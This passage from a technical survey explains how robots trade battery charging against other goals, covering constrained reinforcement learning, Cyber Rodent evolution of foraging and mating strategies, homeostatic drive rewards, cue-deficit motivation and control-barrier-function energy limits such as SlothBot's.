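The program improves the robot's policy by making small changes to the numbers that determine it. If all the averages are above their floors, the program changes the numbers in the direction that raises r₁ fastest. If an average has reached its floor, the program removes the part of the change that would affect that average. If an average has fallen below its floor, the program also adds a correction to bring it back up.

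In an invented example, the policy depends on two settings. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 to r₁ but takes 1 from the battery reward, and raising the second by 1 adds 1 to both rewards. r₁ increases fastest when the program raises the first setting three times as much as the second, but this lowers the battery reward. When the battery reward is at its floor, the program raises both settings equally instead. The average of r₁ still increases, though more slowly, and the battery reward stays the same.

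Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, tested the method on a small artificial problem with three states, three actions and four rewards. One action in one state earned 2 units of r₁ but −1 of another reward that had a floor of zero. A learner that maximised the sum of all four rewards chose this action because the total was positive. It earned more r₁ than the other learners but broke the floor. A second learner optimised r₁ only when no floor was broken, and otherwise optimised the reward that was too low. It eventually satisfied all the floors but did not find the best policy within them. The constrained learner satisfied the floors and found the best policy within them in 20 simulation runs.

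They then varied the floor in a simulation of a robotic arm. The arm earned r₁ for getting close to any of four objects, and a second reward depended on whether it touched a good or a bad one. With no floor, it learned to touch all kinds of objects. With a floor of zero on the second reward, it began to avoid the bad object after about 1,000 attempts but still touched neutral ones. Raising the floor to 0.5 made it concentrate on the good object. The designer still has to choose a number that strongly affects the behaviour, as with a bonus or a penalty.

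In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008), Uchibe and Doya used this method on three real Cyber Rodents, which shared a walled field of 6 by 5 metres with four obstacles and many battery packs. The constraints came from rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, which Uchibe and Doya called "extrinsic". The robots maximised an "intrinsic" reward, which was based on what they could see and evolved as they exchanged genes. These terms are almost the reverse of intrinsic and instrumental value, because the "intrinsic" reward was there to help the robots meet constraints such as capturing packs, which mattered for survival.

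After about 130 minutes, all three robots had learned to forage well enough to keep themselves running in that field. The evolved rewards for seeing packs and other robots encouraged them to approach both. Learning to avoid obstacles took longer than in the group's earlier experiments, which Uchibe and Doya attributed to the slow learning method. Without the constraints, a robot that maximised its intrinsic reward only wandered around.

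Unlike a plain charging bonus, a floor on the average capture rate does not encourage a robot to capture more packs than the floor requires, so the robot can spend the rest of its time on something else. But the floor does not guarantee that the battery never runs flat. If a robot needs a pack every ten minutes, it can meet the required average over two hours by capturing twelve packs in the first hour and none in the second, but it will still run out of charge unless its battery can store all that energy. A lower limit on the state of charge itself would prevent this.

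### Evolving a colony

In an early version of Elfwing's colony, the robots could already forage and mate, and evolution adjusted when they did each and how long they charged after capturing a battery pack. A robot's score was the number of packs it captured in its lifetime. A brief charge counted as much as a full one, so the score favoured leaving each pack as soon as the robot had enough energy to catch the next, even if longer charges would have let it spend more time on other things.

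Each agent in this version kept the genes of the best partner it had met, judged by the partner's estimated score. Elfwing compared this with an ordinary central program that selected the agents with the highest scores. Central selection produced agents that captured more battery packs. The agents that had to mate to pass on their genes mated more often, although the score did not count matings.

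After 40 generations in simulation, he moved the agents to three physical robots, where they evolved for about ten more. The average number of battery packs they captured rose significantly on all three robots. This is better evidence than transfer alone would be, because selection kept improving the agents under real conditions.

*Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007; journal publication 2011) dropped the explicit score. Agents learned to forage and mate from scratch in each lifetime, while evolution adjusted their shaping rewards, their learning settings and the rule for switching between behaviours. The more charge an agent had when it mated, the more likely it now was to produce offspring. In simulation, this method worked about as well as central selection. When the researchers transferred the best solutions to two real robots,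 foraging and mating developed about as well as they had in simulation.

In the hardware tests, real robots learned with the evolved settings, but no colony lived and evolved on its own energy. Elfwing says the two biggest obstacles to running the whole system on hardware were the time that learning and evolution take and the difficulty of keeping the robots' internal batteries charged over long periods. The simplest way to keep them charged was to program the recharging in advance, but he wanted the robots to learn or evolve this ability themselves. In an earlier demonstration, a colony of four had run for hours, which is still very little time for evolution.

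### Choosing between a battery and a mate

The 2014 study examined how agents divide their time when they need energy and mates but cannot pursue both at once. It simulated four Cyber Rodents in a 2.5 by 2.5 metre arena with between 4 and 16 energy sources. Each robot had 20 virtual agents, for a population of 80. An agent lived for 288 seconds, in three turns of 96 seconds, each with a randomly chosen group of companions. Captured energy sources reappeared elsewhere.

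Elfwing and Doya did ten runs of 1,000 generations at each of seven densities of energy sources. On four real robots, one generation would take 96 minutes without breaks, and all 70 runs would take nearly 13 years.

At every step, each agent computed a weighted sum of five inputs:

w₀ + w₁ × charge + w₂ × source + w₃ × tail + w₄ × face

Charge is the robot's energy level. The next three inputs increase as the robot gets closer to an energy source, another robot's tail-lamp and another robot's face, respectively, and each is −1 when the robot cannot see that object. Evolution set the five weights in the sum. If the sum was above zero, the robot chose mating, and otherwise it chose foraging. When it chose mating but could see no face, it waited and kept track of the other robot's tail-lamp in case that robot turned round.

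Hypothetical weights show how the choice depends on charge. Let the five weights be 0.7, 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6, and suppose that the agent sees an energy source and a tail-lamp at middling distances, so that both inputs are 0.5. Then

0.7 + charge + 0.1 + 0.3 − 1.6 = charge − 0.5

and the agent waits for the other robot only if its battery is more than half full. If the energy source is right beside it, the threshold falls to 0.4, since the agent can afford to wait longer when it can recharge quickly. Raising the weight for the face from 1.6 to 2.1 moves the first threshold from 0.5 to 1, so the agent never waits. It would still mate if it saw a face nearby.

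Almost all the evolved agents foraged if they saw only an energy source and mated if they saw only another robot's face. They differed when they saw both an energy source and another robot's tail-lamp. "Foragers" always went for the energy. "Trackers" waited for the other robot if their charge was above a threshold, which varied with their distances from the energy source and the other robot.

Foragers dominated in 33 of the 70 populations and trackers in 28, and the other nine were mixed. The mixed populations were unusually successful. At four of the seven densities, the population with the most offspring was mixed. Elfwing and Doya examined one of these four populations in detail, from the arena with only four energy sources. Its foragers and trackers differed clearly in two of the five weights, the constant and the one for the face.

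| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical charge needed before waiting | 100% (never wait) | 40% |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average charge when mating | 81% | 77% |
| Matings per life, if all agents are of this type | about 10 | about 13 |
| Offspring per life, if all agents are of this type | about 16 | about 20 |

The foragers spent an extra fifth of their lives looking for energy, but had only 4 percentage points more charge than the trackers when they mated. Much of that foraging brought little benefit, because a nearly fully charged robot can store little more energy. The trackers used that time to find mates.

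The number of offspring depended on how often an agent mated and on how much charge it and its partners had. The reported averages fit a simple rule:

offspring ≈ matings × (own charge + partner's charge)

For a population of foragers this gives 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or about 16, and for a population of trackers it gives 13 × (0.77 + 0.77), or about 20. Charge therefore mattered for reproduction as well as survival. An agent whose battery was full when it mated was twice as likely to produce offspring of its own as one whose battery was half full, although both earned the same reward of 1. Because this difference did not affect the learned behaviours, it could influence the choice between food and mates only through the evolved weights.

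### Why both strategies survived

To find out why the population kept any foragers if trackers have more offspring, Elfwing and Doya mixed agents from the same population in fixed proportions and measured how many offspring each type had. Foragers mated about 10 times when all the other agents were foragers, and almost 13 times when most were trackers. A rare forager could drive from one energy source to the next while the trackers followed its movements and positioned themselves to mate. It mated nearly as often as they did and had slightly more charge each time. Elfwing and Doya compare the foragers to parasites for this reason.

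When foragers were common, most robots went for energy at the same time and none waited, so trackers did better. The two types had equal numbers of offspring when about a quarter of the agents, or one in each group of four, were foragers. Foragers had more offspring when they were rarer than that and fewer when they were more common, so the mixture was stable.

The trackers had also begun to split into two types. "Strong" trackers waited in most situations and had a typical threshold of 22 per cent charge. "Weak" trackers had a threshold of 48 per cent and waited only when they were well charged and an energy source was close. A population of only weak trackers averaged 18.2 offspring per agent, compared with 19.7 for strong trackers and 16.2 for foragers. Several mixtures of the three types were also stable.

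These measurements show how the mixture could last in one population, but they do not explain the 33 populations where foragers took over. If a few trackers could always do better among foragers, trackers should have spread there too. They may not have spread because waiting helps only if the agents are good at mating once the other robot turns round. That skill varied a lot between runs, and each time step saved per mating was associated with roughly one extra offspring.

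Doya and Taniguchi's later summary describes foragers as agents that mate only after charging fully. In the 2014 results, however, foragers mated whenever they saw a face, at an average charge of 81 per cent, but did not wait for a chance to mate.

### Why scarcity made no difference

Elfwing and Doya varied the number of energy sources to test whether agents became more cautious about energy when it was scarce, and found no effect on which strategies evolved. With more sources, agents had more charge when they mated and therefore more offspring, but neither foragers nor trackers became consistently more common.

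The test may not have made energy scarce enough. Even in the population from the arena with four sources, the lowest density, the agents were about 80 per cent full when they mated. Each source reappeared as soon as a robot captured it, so the supply never ran out. With fewer sources the robots had to drive further, but the arena was small enough that a source was never far away, and they could see one from up to 2 metres. The result shows that the choice was not very sensitive to density when energy was fairly easy to find. Sources that took time to recover, like the lamps' share of the power in the Brussels arena, would be a harder test.

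The typical tracker waited for a mate when its battery was more than 40 per cent full and went for energy when it was below that. Nobody set this threshold by hand, and it changed with the distance to the nearest energy source. Foragers preferred energy to waiting for a mate, whatever their charge.

### Mating instead of a job

The Cyber Rodents show how a robot can divide its time between two goals that its designers built in, neither of which is a job for an owner. Doya's early account says that such robots would probably not be of practical use for housekeeping or caring for patients in the near future, since the project aimed to understand minds and emotions.

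If the second reward were for delivering parcels instead of mating, a robot should have less reason to stay fully charged, as long as it could reach its next charge. A parcel is worth the same whether the robot that delivers it has 40 per cent charge or 90, while a Cyber Rodent with 90 per cent charge was more than twice as likely to reproduce when it mated as one with 40 per cent. The designer of a delivery robot therefore could not use the tracker's threshold of 40 per cent to decide where to set the limit. The designer also could not leave the decision to this kind of evolution, because the number of offspring does not measure how many parcels a robot delivers.

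Elfwing trained simulated Cyber Rodents on a task closer to a job, in which a robot had to find a battery pack and carry it back to its nest. The pack was the item to be delivered, so the robot did not have to choose between delivering it and recharging from it.

Doya and Taniguchi propose that robots should first acquire the ability to survive and reproduce, and that people should then add "social rewards" for the tasks they want done, much as they train animals or educate children. They argue that this would be the surest way to build autonomous machines as flexible as humans, though they admit that it is an indirect approach to a well-defined task. The robot would already have two other goals, so its owner would have to make the social reward large enough to compete with both. Like the designer of any charging bonus, the owner would have to decide how much each reward should be worth relative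 to the others.

The group later built two-wheeled robots around smartphones, which already contain a camera, other sensors and a fast processor. According to *Adaptive Systems Group*, an OIST web page on the group's research, these robots can stand up and balance. They recharge at wireless charging bases instead of capturing battery packs, and they reproduce by showing each other their genes as QR codes on their screens. The group is now redesigning the hardware to be more reliable and manage energy more efficiently.

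## Robots that act on an energy deficit

The Cyber Rodents received a fixed reward for each battery pack, but some designs make charging worth more when the robot has less energy. The idea comes from the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that bodily needs create a tension called drive, and that animals repeat whatever reduces it. Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a reward function in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They developed their theory to explain animal behaviour and tested it in simulation, but a robot's designer can use the same formula.

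### Reward for reducing a deficit

In this theory, every quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or stored energy, has a preferred level. The drive D grows with the distance from those levels. For a robot with one battery and a preferred level of 100 per cent, a simple version is

D = k(100 − charge)²

where k is a weight that sets how much the drive counts against other rewards. The reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

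r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose k is 1 and each visit to the charger adds 20 percentage points of charge. A visit at 20 per cent charge lowers the drive from 6,400 to 3,600, so the robot earns 2,800. A visit at 80 per cent lowers it from 400 to 0, so the robot earns only 400. The robot loses reward as its battery runs down and the drive rises, so it cannot gain reward overall by draining its battery to recharge it, as the can-collecting robot could with a large bonus.

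Squaring the gap also makes the robot cautious. At 50 per cent charge, a certain gain of 20 points earns a reward of 1,600. If a second charger is equally likely to provide 40 points or nothing, perhaps because other robots use it, the expected reward is only 1,200. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents likewise learned to prefer a steady supply of energy to an erratic one with the same average.

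They also examined adding a fixed bonus to the drive reduction, as a model of why people overeat very tasty food. With a squared drive and k at 1, a bonus T for each meal of size K has the same effect as raising the preferred level by T ÷ 2K. For a robot with a preferred level of 70 per cent that gains 20 points per visit, a bonus of 400 would raise that level to 80 per cent in effect. If each visit added only 5 points, the same bonus would raise it to 110 per cent, and the robot would still try to charge when its battery was full.

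### The standing cost of a deficit

The discounted sum of these rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot cannot change the initial drive D₀, so it maximizes its reward by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the preferred level, and the same algebra works for a robot that runs indefinitely.

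The drive-reduction reward therefore penalises a robot on every step it spends with an energy deficit. With γ at 0.9 and k at 1, a robot that stays at 80 per cent charge has a drive of 400 and is penalised a tenth of that, 40 units, on every step. Potential-based shaping has no such penalty because it multiplies the next state's potential by γ, which the drive-reduction reward does not do.

Without discounting, the factor 1 − γ is zero and only the starting and final drives affect the total reward. A robot could then let its battery fall almost to empty and recharge much later without losing any reward. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal with this kind of reward must discount the future to stay stable, because otherwise it has no reason to correct a deficit promptly.

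If the robot's battery runs out and it stops permanently, the sum ends early and the last drive does not cancel. The remaining term equals the penalty for staying at an empty battery forever, so the reward gives the robot no incentive to escape a deficit by shutting down permanently.

A drive also gives a learning robot feedback before its battery is empty, whereas a depletion penalty comes too late if nobody revives the robot. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its preferred level without knowing which actions were harmful. At each step it could move one unit closer or further away. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from that level. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. But these agents could always correct a mistake on the next step, which a robot across the building from its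 charger can't do.

### How the weight sets the charging threshold

To choose between charging and working, the robot has to compare the drive reduction with the task reward. Suppose that it could earn 1,000 units by working for as long as a charging visit takes. This roughly fits the office robot, which needs about 1,000 seconds to gain 20 per cent charge and earns one unit for every second of work. A robot that looks one visit ahead leaves for the charger once a visit is worth more than 1,000. At charge c, the visit is worth

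k × [(100 − c)² − (80 − c)²] = k × (3,600 − 40c)

With k at 1, this equals 1,000 when c is 65 per cent. Halving k lowers the threshold to 40 per cent.

| Weight k | Value of a visit at 20% charge | Value of a visit at 80% charge | Robot leaves for the charger at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 700 | 100 | never |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | 200 | 40% |
| 1 | 2,800 | 400 | 65% |
| 2 | 5,600 | 800 | 77.5% |

With k at 0.25, a visit to the charger is worth only 900 even when the battery is empty, so the robot works until it runs flat. The threshold also depends on the value of the work. If the work is worth 2,000 instead of 1,000, a robot with k at 1 keeps working until its battery falls to 40 per cent. That may suit an owner with an urgent job, but if the work is worth more than 3,600, this robot will also run flat.

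The robot looks only one visit ahead, so it counts the drive that charging removes but not the drive that later work adds back. Over a complete work–refuel cycle, the two amounts cancel, so k would not affect a robot that planned far ahead without discounting. It would recharge exactly when the task reward alone made that worthwhile.

With discounting, k still matters because the robot is penalized for as long as it has an energy deficit. The office robot's best policy never filled more than a quarter of its battery, so with k at 1 its drive would never fall below 5,625. At its discount factor of 0.9997 per second, the penalty would be about 1.7 units every second, more than the 1 unit it earns per second of work. It would do better to charge fully and never leave the charger. A value of k that gives a sensible threshold to a robot that plans a short way ahead can stop one that plans further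 ahead from doing its job properly, so a designer who changes how far ahead the robot plans also has to choose k again.

*An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) proposed a framework in which such priorities can change during the robot's life. The framework represents the robot's goals, which may conflict, as drives and keeps their levels comparable. The resulting rewards work with existing methods for learning from several rewards at once. In the example above, changing a drive's priority would mean changing k. If the robot moved to a building with fewer chargers, raising k from 0.5 to 1 would make it leave at 65 per cent instead of 40. It would still trade charge against work, unlike a robot that uses constrained learning to keep its battery reward above a floor.

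### Fast and slow metabolisms

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, studied how a robot's energy use changes what it learns from a drive. They simulated the robot on a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations and gave it no task. Its battery held up to 50 units, with a preferred level of 30. It used 0.1, 1 or 3 units per step, depending on its "metabolism", so a battery at the preferred level lasted 300, 30 or 10 steps without charging.

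The agent earned 1 point for being at its preferred charge level. Below that level, it lost one point per step for each unit of charge it was short, and above it, half a point for each unit of surplus. Berto and colleagues call this drive reduction, but the agent was penalized for the size of its deficit, not rewarded for reducing it. Keramati and Gutkin's result implies that the two kinds of reward favour the same policies if they use the same drive and the agent never dies.

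Penalizing an energy deficit and rewarding its reduction can lead to different behavior when the battery can run flat. Suppose that all stations provide 3 units per step and a fast agent reaches one with 10 units left. It uses energy as quickly as it charges, so its deficit stays at 20 units and it loses 20 points on every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 200 points. If the agent leaves and lets its battery run out, it loses only about 92 points before its life ends, because the formula has no separate penalty for a flat battery. With a reward for reducing the deficit, staying would earn zero and leaving would lose points, so the agent would stay.

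Each agent trained for 25,000 lives of at most 5,000 steps. It acted at random at first and gradually relied more on what it had learned. When all stations provided 3 units per step, the slow agent's rewards rose noticeably after about 13,000 lives. When the stations provided 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, they rose after about 10,000 lives, apparently because the weakest station suited the agent better. When all stations were equal, the fast agent's lives stayed short until near the end of training, when it took few random actions. From some starting positions, it could not reach any station in time.

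| Energy used per step | Strategy with equal stations | Strategy with different stations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stay near a station and charge as soon as a deficit appears | Stay near the weakest station |
| 1 | Stay inside or very close to a station, usually slightly above 30 | Use mainly the stations that provide 2 or 4 units, and avoid the weakest |
| 3 | Stay inside the nearest station | Stay inside the strongest station, often with a full battery |

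Berto and colleagues then tested the learned policies in 50 runs that started at the preferred level. When the stations differed in strength, the starting position strongly affected the result. The slow agent kept its battery close to 30 units when it started near a weak station. Near a strong one, it sometimes charged fully and then waited 200 steps for its battery to fall from 50 units to 30, and sometimes waited for a deficit before charging. The other two agents also varied between these strategies, but were worse at staying near the preferred level.

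This inconsistency may come partly from what the agent could sense. The study lists the absolute size of the drive among the controller's inputs, so 20 units of charge (a deficit of 10) looked the same as 40 (a surplus of 10), although the agent should charge only at 20.

The reward does not fully support Berto and colleagues' interpretation of the fast agent's full battery as a safe choice when survival is at risk. At the strongest station, the fast agent gained 1 unit per step and could have kept its battery close to 30 by stepping outside for one step in every four. It would then have lost about 1 point per step on average, compared with 10 for sitting there with a full battery. This would also have been safe in the simulation, where energy use never varied. A real robot with an unreliable battery gauge would have a better reason to keep a large surplus.

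In a second set of experiments, each station also gave a fixed "pleasure" of between 1 and 4 points, regardless of the agent's charge, which works like a charging bonus. When all stations charged equally fast, the slow agent spent most of its time in the most pleasurable one and no longer kept its charge at the preferred level. The fast agent went to the nearest station, as it had without pleasure. When the stations charged at different speeds, the slow agent divided its time between the weakest station, which suited its energy use, and the most pleasurable one, and it stayed at the preferred level in most tests.

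None of these experiments gave the robot a job, so they do not show how much work it would give up to keep its battery near 30 units. They also all took place on a grid where nothing unexpected happened. Research on drives has continued on physical robots and in biology. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a robot study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi that uses reinforcement learning for homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to what animals eat.

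### Choosing by deficit and cue

A robot can also act on its deficits without learning from rewards. McFarland and Spier proposed the cue-deficit rule for this. For each need, the robot multiplies its deficit by the strength of a cue that reflects how available the remedy appears. It then chooses the activity with the largest product.

Suppose a robot has an energy deficit of 60 and a work deficit of 40 because parcels are waiting. It detects the charger faintly, with a cue of 0.3, and the parcels more clearly, with a cue of 0.5. Multiplying each deficit by its cue gives 18 for charging and 20 for work, so the robot keeps working. If it then passes close to the charger and that cue rises to 0.5, charging scores 30 and the robot stops to recharge. The rule lets the robot use a charger on its way without planning a route. But if the charger is out of sight, its cue is zero, so charging scores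 zero even when the battery is almost empty.

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used a variant that avoids this. Their robot computed the motivation for each need as

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

so a large deficit still sent it searching when it could see no remedy. The setting α determined how strongly the sight of a resource increased the motivation.

Lewis and Cañamero tested the formula on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena 2 metres square. The robot had two simulated needs, energy and water. Red balls represented food and green balls represented drink, and each "bite" reduced the corresponding deficit by 10. Both deficits rose by 0.4 per second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. With both at 20, it had 200 seconds to find food and drink. The experiment did not involve the robot's real battery, which the researchers recharged during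 breaks between runs.

### The cost of switching

One objection to the cue-deficit rule is that it compares only the robot's current needs and ignores the time it takes to travel between resources. If the two deficits are nearly equal, the robot may take a little of one resource, then leave before it has taken enough because the other deficit is now larger. Roboticists call this switching back and forth "dithering".

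In Lewis and Cañamero's arena, the robot's two deficits together rose by 0.8 per second, and one bite reduced them by 10, which offset 12.5 seconds of that rise. If the robot needed 30 seconds to walk from one resource to the other, its deficits would rise by 24 in total on each walk. With only one bite at each stop, it would die even though it always attended to its larger need. It would have to take at least two or three bites at each stop to survive.

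A robot that uses a squared drive and plans only one visit ahead can have the same problem. With deficits of 50 and 45 and a visit that removes 10, it earns 900 for reducing the larger deficit and 800 for reducing the smaller one. After one visit, the first deficit is 40 and another visit there would earn only 700, so the robot switches. A robot that plans further ahead with discounting would take the journey into account, because both deficits reduce its reward on the way. In an earlier experiment, Berto and colleagues found that agents balanced several needs when they took long-term effects into account, but favoured a single need when they did not.

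Lewis and Cañamero's formula has no penalty for switching between needs, but a higher α can partly make up for this by keeping the robot at one resource for longer. Suppose the robot is eating, with a food cue of 2, while its drink deficit is 60 and it can see nothing to drink. It leaves when its food motivation falls below 60. With α at 0.1, it eats until its food deficit is down to 50; with α at 0.35, until it is about 35; and with α at 0.6, until it is about 27.

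Higher values of α also make the robot more likely to stop for a nearby resource when it needs the other one more. This matters little when both are easy to reach. In the first experiment, four food and four drink resources were in plain view, and the robot survived all 40 six-minute runs. Its average "discomfort", a measure based on both deficits, fell from 49.8 with the lowest α to 27.1 with the highest.

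In the second experiment, all the food was in one area and all the drink in another, and a box in the middle of the arena blocked the robot's view. Lewis and Cañamero ran each setting ten times.

| Setting of α | Runs in which the robot died | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Varying | 5 | 61.9 |

With α at 0.1, the robot moved on before it had taken enough, and in nine of ten runs both deficits grew until one killed it. This is strong evidence that leaving too early is dangerous when resources are far apart. With α at 0.6, the robot had the lowest average discomfort but died in four runs, compared with two at 0.35. It spent more time reducing the smaller deficit, which lowered its average discomfort but let the larger deficit get closer to 100. Ten runs per setting are too few to establish a real difference between two deaths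 and four.

Varying α was meant to make the robot persistent without making it easily distracted. A simulated "pleasure hormone" rose when the robot started to satisfy a need, increased α, and then lost half its effect in about three seconds. The robot stayed at a resource about as long as with a fixed α of 0.35, but while searching, it was distracted about as rarely as with 0.1. It still died in five of ten runs. Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone's settings to improve survival, so a better version may be possible.

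Another way to stop dithering is to build in a regular cycle. *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* describes a physical robot whose control equations make it travel repeatedly between two goal locations. These could be a work site and a charger, although the cycle did not depend on the robot's energy.

In the third experiment, drink was scarce, with six food resources and two drink resources around the box. Without extra pleasure hormone, the robot died in four of ten runs. When Lewis and Cañamero released extra hormone each time it drank, regardless of how much the drink reduced its deficit, it died once. When they released the extra hormone for food instead, it died three times.

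The extra hormone resembles a charging bonus, but the robot did not learn from it. It only made the robot stay longer at the resource, which was useful because the next drink might be hard to find. Lewis and Cañamero warn that a robot could also find a resource very pleasurable even if the resource did little to reduce its deficits. If docking triggered the extra hormone, a robot might stay too long at a charger that supplied hardly any power, much as Floreano's Khepera stayed on a charging patch that no longer worked.

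## SlothBot and energy as a hard limit

A robot with an energy drive will still run its battery flat if the reward for its task is high enough. Magnus Egerstedt, Gennaro Notomista and colleagues developed an approach at the Georgia Institute of Technology that prevents this by setting an energy constraint. The robot does as much of its task as the constraint allows.

Notomista (2020), in *Long-Duration Robot Autonomy*, warns that if a controller weighs work against stored energy, the designer has to tune it carefully or robots may "trade survivability for shorter-term rewards". In the lecture slides *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring* (2023), he adds that there is no single right way to combine objectives, since a designer could add or multiply them. Constraints avoid that choice because the robot has to meet all of them. Ecology inspired this use of constraints,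 since the limits of a habitat shape how animals behave. Egerstedt, the sloth expert Jonathan Pauli and colleagues set out the idea in *Robot ecology* (2018).

### A margin that may not fall below zero

Notomista's slides define the robot's energy margin as

h = charge − reserve − energy needed to reach the charger

Suppose the battery loses 0.5 per cent of its capacity every second away from the charger, and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second. Driving home at full speed then uses 0.5 per cent per metre. With a reserve of 10 per cent, a robot 40 metres from the charger needs 20 per cent for the trip, so it must have at least 30 per cent. If it has 40 per cent, h is 10.

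The controller could ignore h until it reached zero, but the robot would then have to turn round instantly. A control barrier function makes the change gradual by also limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

If a is 0.1 per second, h may fall by at most a tenth of its current value each second. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so it never becomes negative. The margin h is a control barrier function only if the robot always has a command that satisfies this inequality.

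Driving directly away from the charger at full speed lowers h by 1 point a second, because the charge falls by 0.5 and the energy needed to get home rises by 0.5. Standing still lowers h by 0.5 a second, and driving home at full speed leaves it unchanged. The inequality therefore sets a speed limit that depends on the margin.

| Margin h | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Drive away at full speed |
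| 7.5 | Drive away at up to 0.5 metres per second |
| 5 | Keep its distance from the charger, but not increase it |
| 2.5 | Approach the charger at 0.5 metres per second or faster |
| 0 | Drive home at full speed |

At each moment, the controller takes the task's command, û, and finds the closest permitted command, u, by minimising ‖u − û‖². If û is already permitted, the controller uses it unchanged. If û is always to drive away from the charger, a robot that starts 40 metres from the charger with 40 per cent charge goes about 3 metres further, turns round, and reaches the charger a minute after the start with just over 10 per cent charge.

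In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) call this "persistification" because it lets a robot continue a task for much longer than a single charge would allow. The designer can write the task controller without considering the battery.

The model assumes that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power. This assumption is conservative, and it also keeps the robot from getting stuck. If standing still used no energy in the model, the robot could satisfy the constraint by stopping where h is zero and staying there forever, without working or charging.

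### Keeping the charge between two limits

The 2019 version uses a different margin, (upper limit − charge) × (charge − lower limit), which is positive only while the charge is between the two limits. The controller uses a map of how fast the robot would charge at each place, instead of including the distance to the charger in the margin. The map can represent charging stations or moving patches of sunlight.

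A command affects the charge only indirectly, by moving the robot to a place where it charges faster or slower. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore add a second margin, which accounts for how fast the first is changing, and apply the inequality to that. The robot steers by the slope of the charging map, but far from a charger the map may be almost flat and give little guidance. The margin in the 2023 slides avoids this by using the distance directly.

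A lower limit on charge sends the robot to the charger but does not keep it there until the battery is full. Notomista and Egerstedt add a second requirement, that the charge should keep rising towards the upper limit. The controller can break this requirement, but incurs a penalty that is larger once the robot has started charging. In simulation, the robot visited the charging areas less often with this requirement, so it departed less from its task over the whole run.

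They also prefer full charges because they expect this to prolong battery life. The decision doesn't depend on the value of the work, whereas the office robot did better with partial charges because its work lost value with time. Somebody also has to choose the weight of the penalty for leaving the charger early, although one reason for using constraints was to avoid such weights.

### Seven robots on a test floor

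Notomista and Egerstedt tested the method on seven small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robots had to spread out over a floor of 4.5 by 3.5 metres so that every point was close to one of them. Each robot moved towards the centre of the area that was closer to it than to any other robot. Wireless chargers stood along one edge of the floor.

The measured charge of all seven robots stayed between the two limits throughout. Coverage got worse when some robots left to recharge and improved when all the available robots were free to work. With unlimited energy, they would have settled into a stable, evenly spread arrangement. Notomista and Egerstedt plot the difference over time but do not quantify the overall loss.

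In a later version, the task is also written as a constraint, and the robot uses as little effort as possible while meeting its task and energy constraints. Notomista's thesis describes a test in which six robots covered an area while avoiding two others that acted as obstacles. The six robots had simulated batteries, and each recharged twice without its charge falling below the minimum.

Both tests are evidence that the controller can keep robots charged when it has a good model of their energy use and a charger is nearby. They are weaker evidence about long deployments, because the floor was small and flat and the chargers never moved.

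### SlothBot in the garden

SlothBot is a solar-powered robot that hangs from a cable and monitors its surroundings. Egerstedt got the idea from the sloths he saw in Costa Rica. According to Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot*, the version that went to the Atlanta Botanical Garden in June 2020 was about 3 feet (0.9 metres) long and ran along a 100-foot (30-metre) cable between two trees. It measured temperature, weather and carbon dioxide, moved only when necessary, and looked for sunlight when its batteries needed recharging.

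SlothBot came out of the same research, but Notomista ran it with a simpler rule. The barrier controller works only if some command can keep the charge above the limit, and there may be no such command during a long spell of dark weather.

SlothBot instead switches between three modes. It monitors its surroundings for a set time, then sleeps for a set time if its charge is adequate or shuts down if its battery is low. After a shutdown, it restarts only when its charge reaches a higher level, which prevents it from switching on and off repeatedly. During sleep and shutdown, the motors, environmental sensors and main computer are off. The computer draws about 500 milliamps, more than six times as much as the microcontroller that turns it on and off.

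These are fixed thresholds, like those of EcoBot-II. A low battery only delays SlothBot, because its solar panels can charge it while it hangs still. But it cannot move while shut down, so if it shuts down in the shade, it has to wait for the sun to reach it.

Before the robot went to the garden, Notomista left it outdoors for two months, from April to June 2020. Its battery lasts about two days when the motors aren't running, and in one week of April it recharged three times. An earlier, smaller prototype had spent 24 hours outdoors with a battery that lasted about 12 hours. Notomista reports the battery's voltage and current during the two months but not how much monitoring the robot missed while it was off, so the effect on its task is unknown.

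*Georgia Tech's SlothBot is Engineered to be Slow*, an article from the engineering society ASME, describes the robot hanging in the garden, where squirrels sat on it. The article doesn't give performance figures either.

### Random journeys and blocked actions

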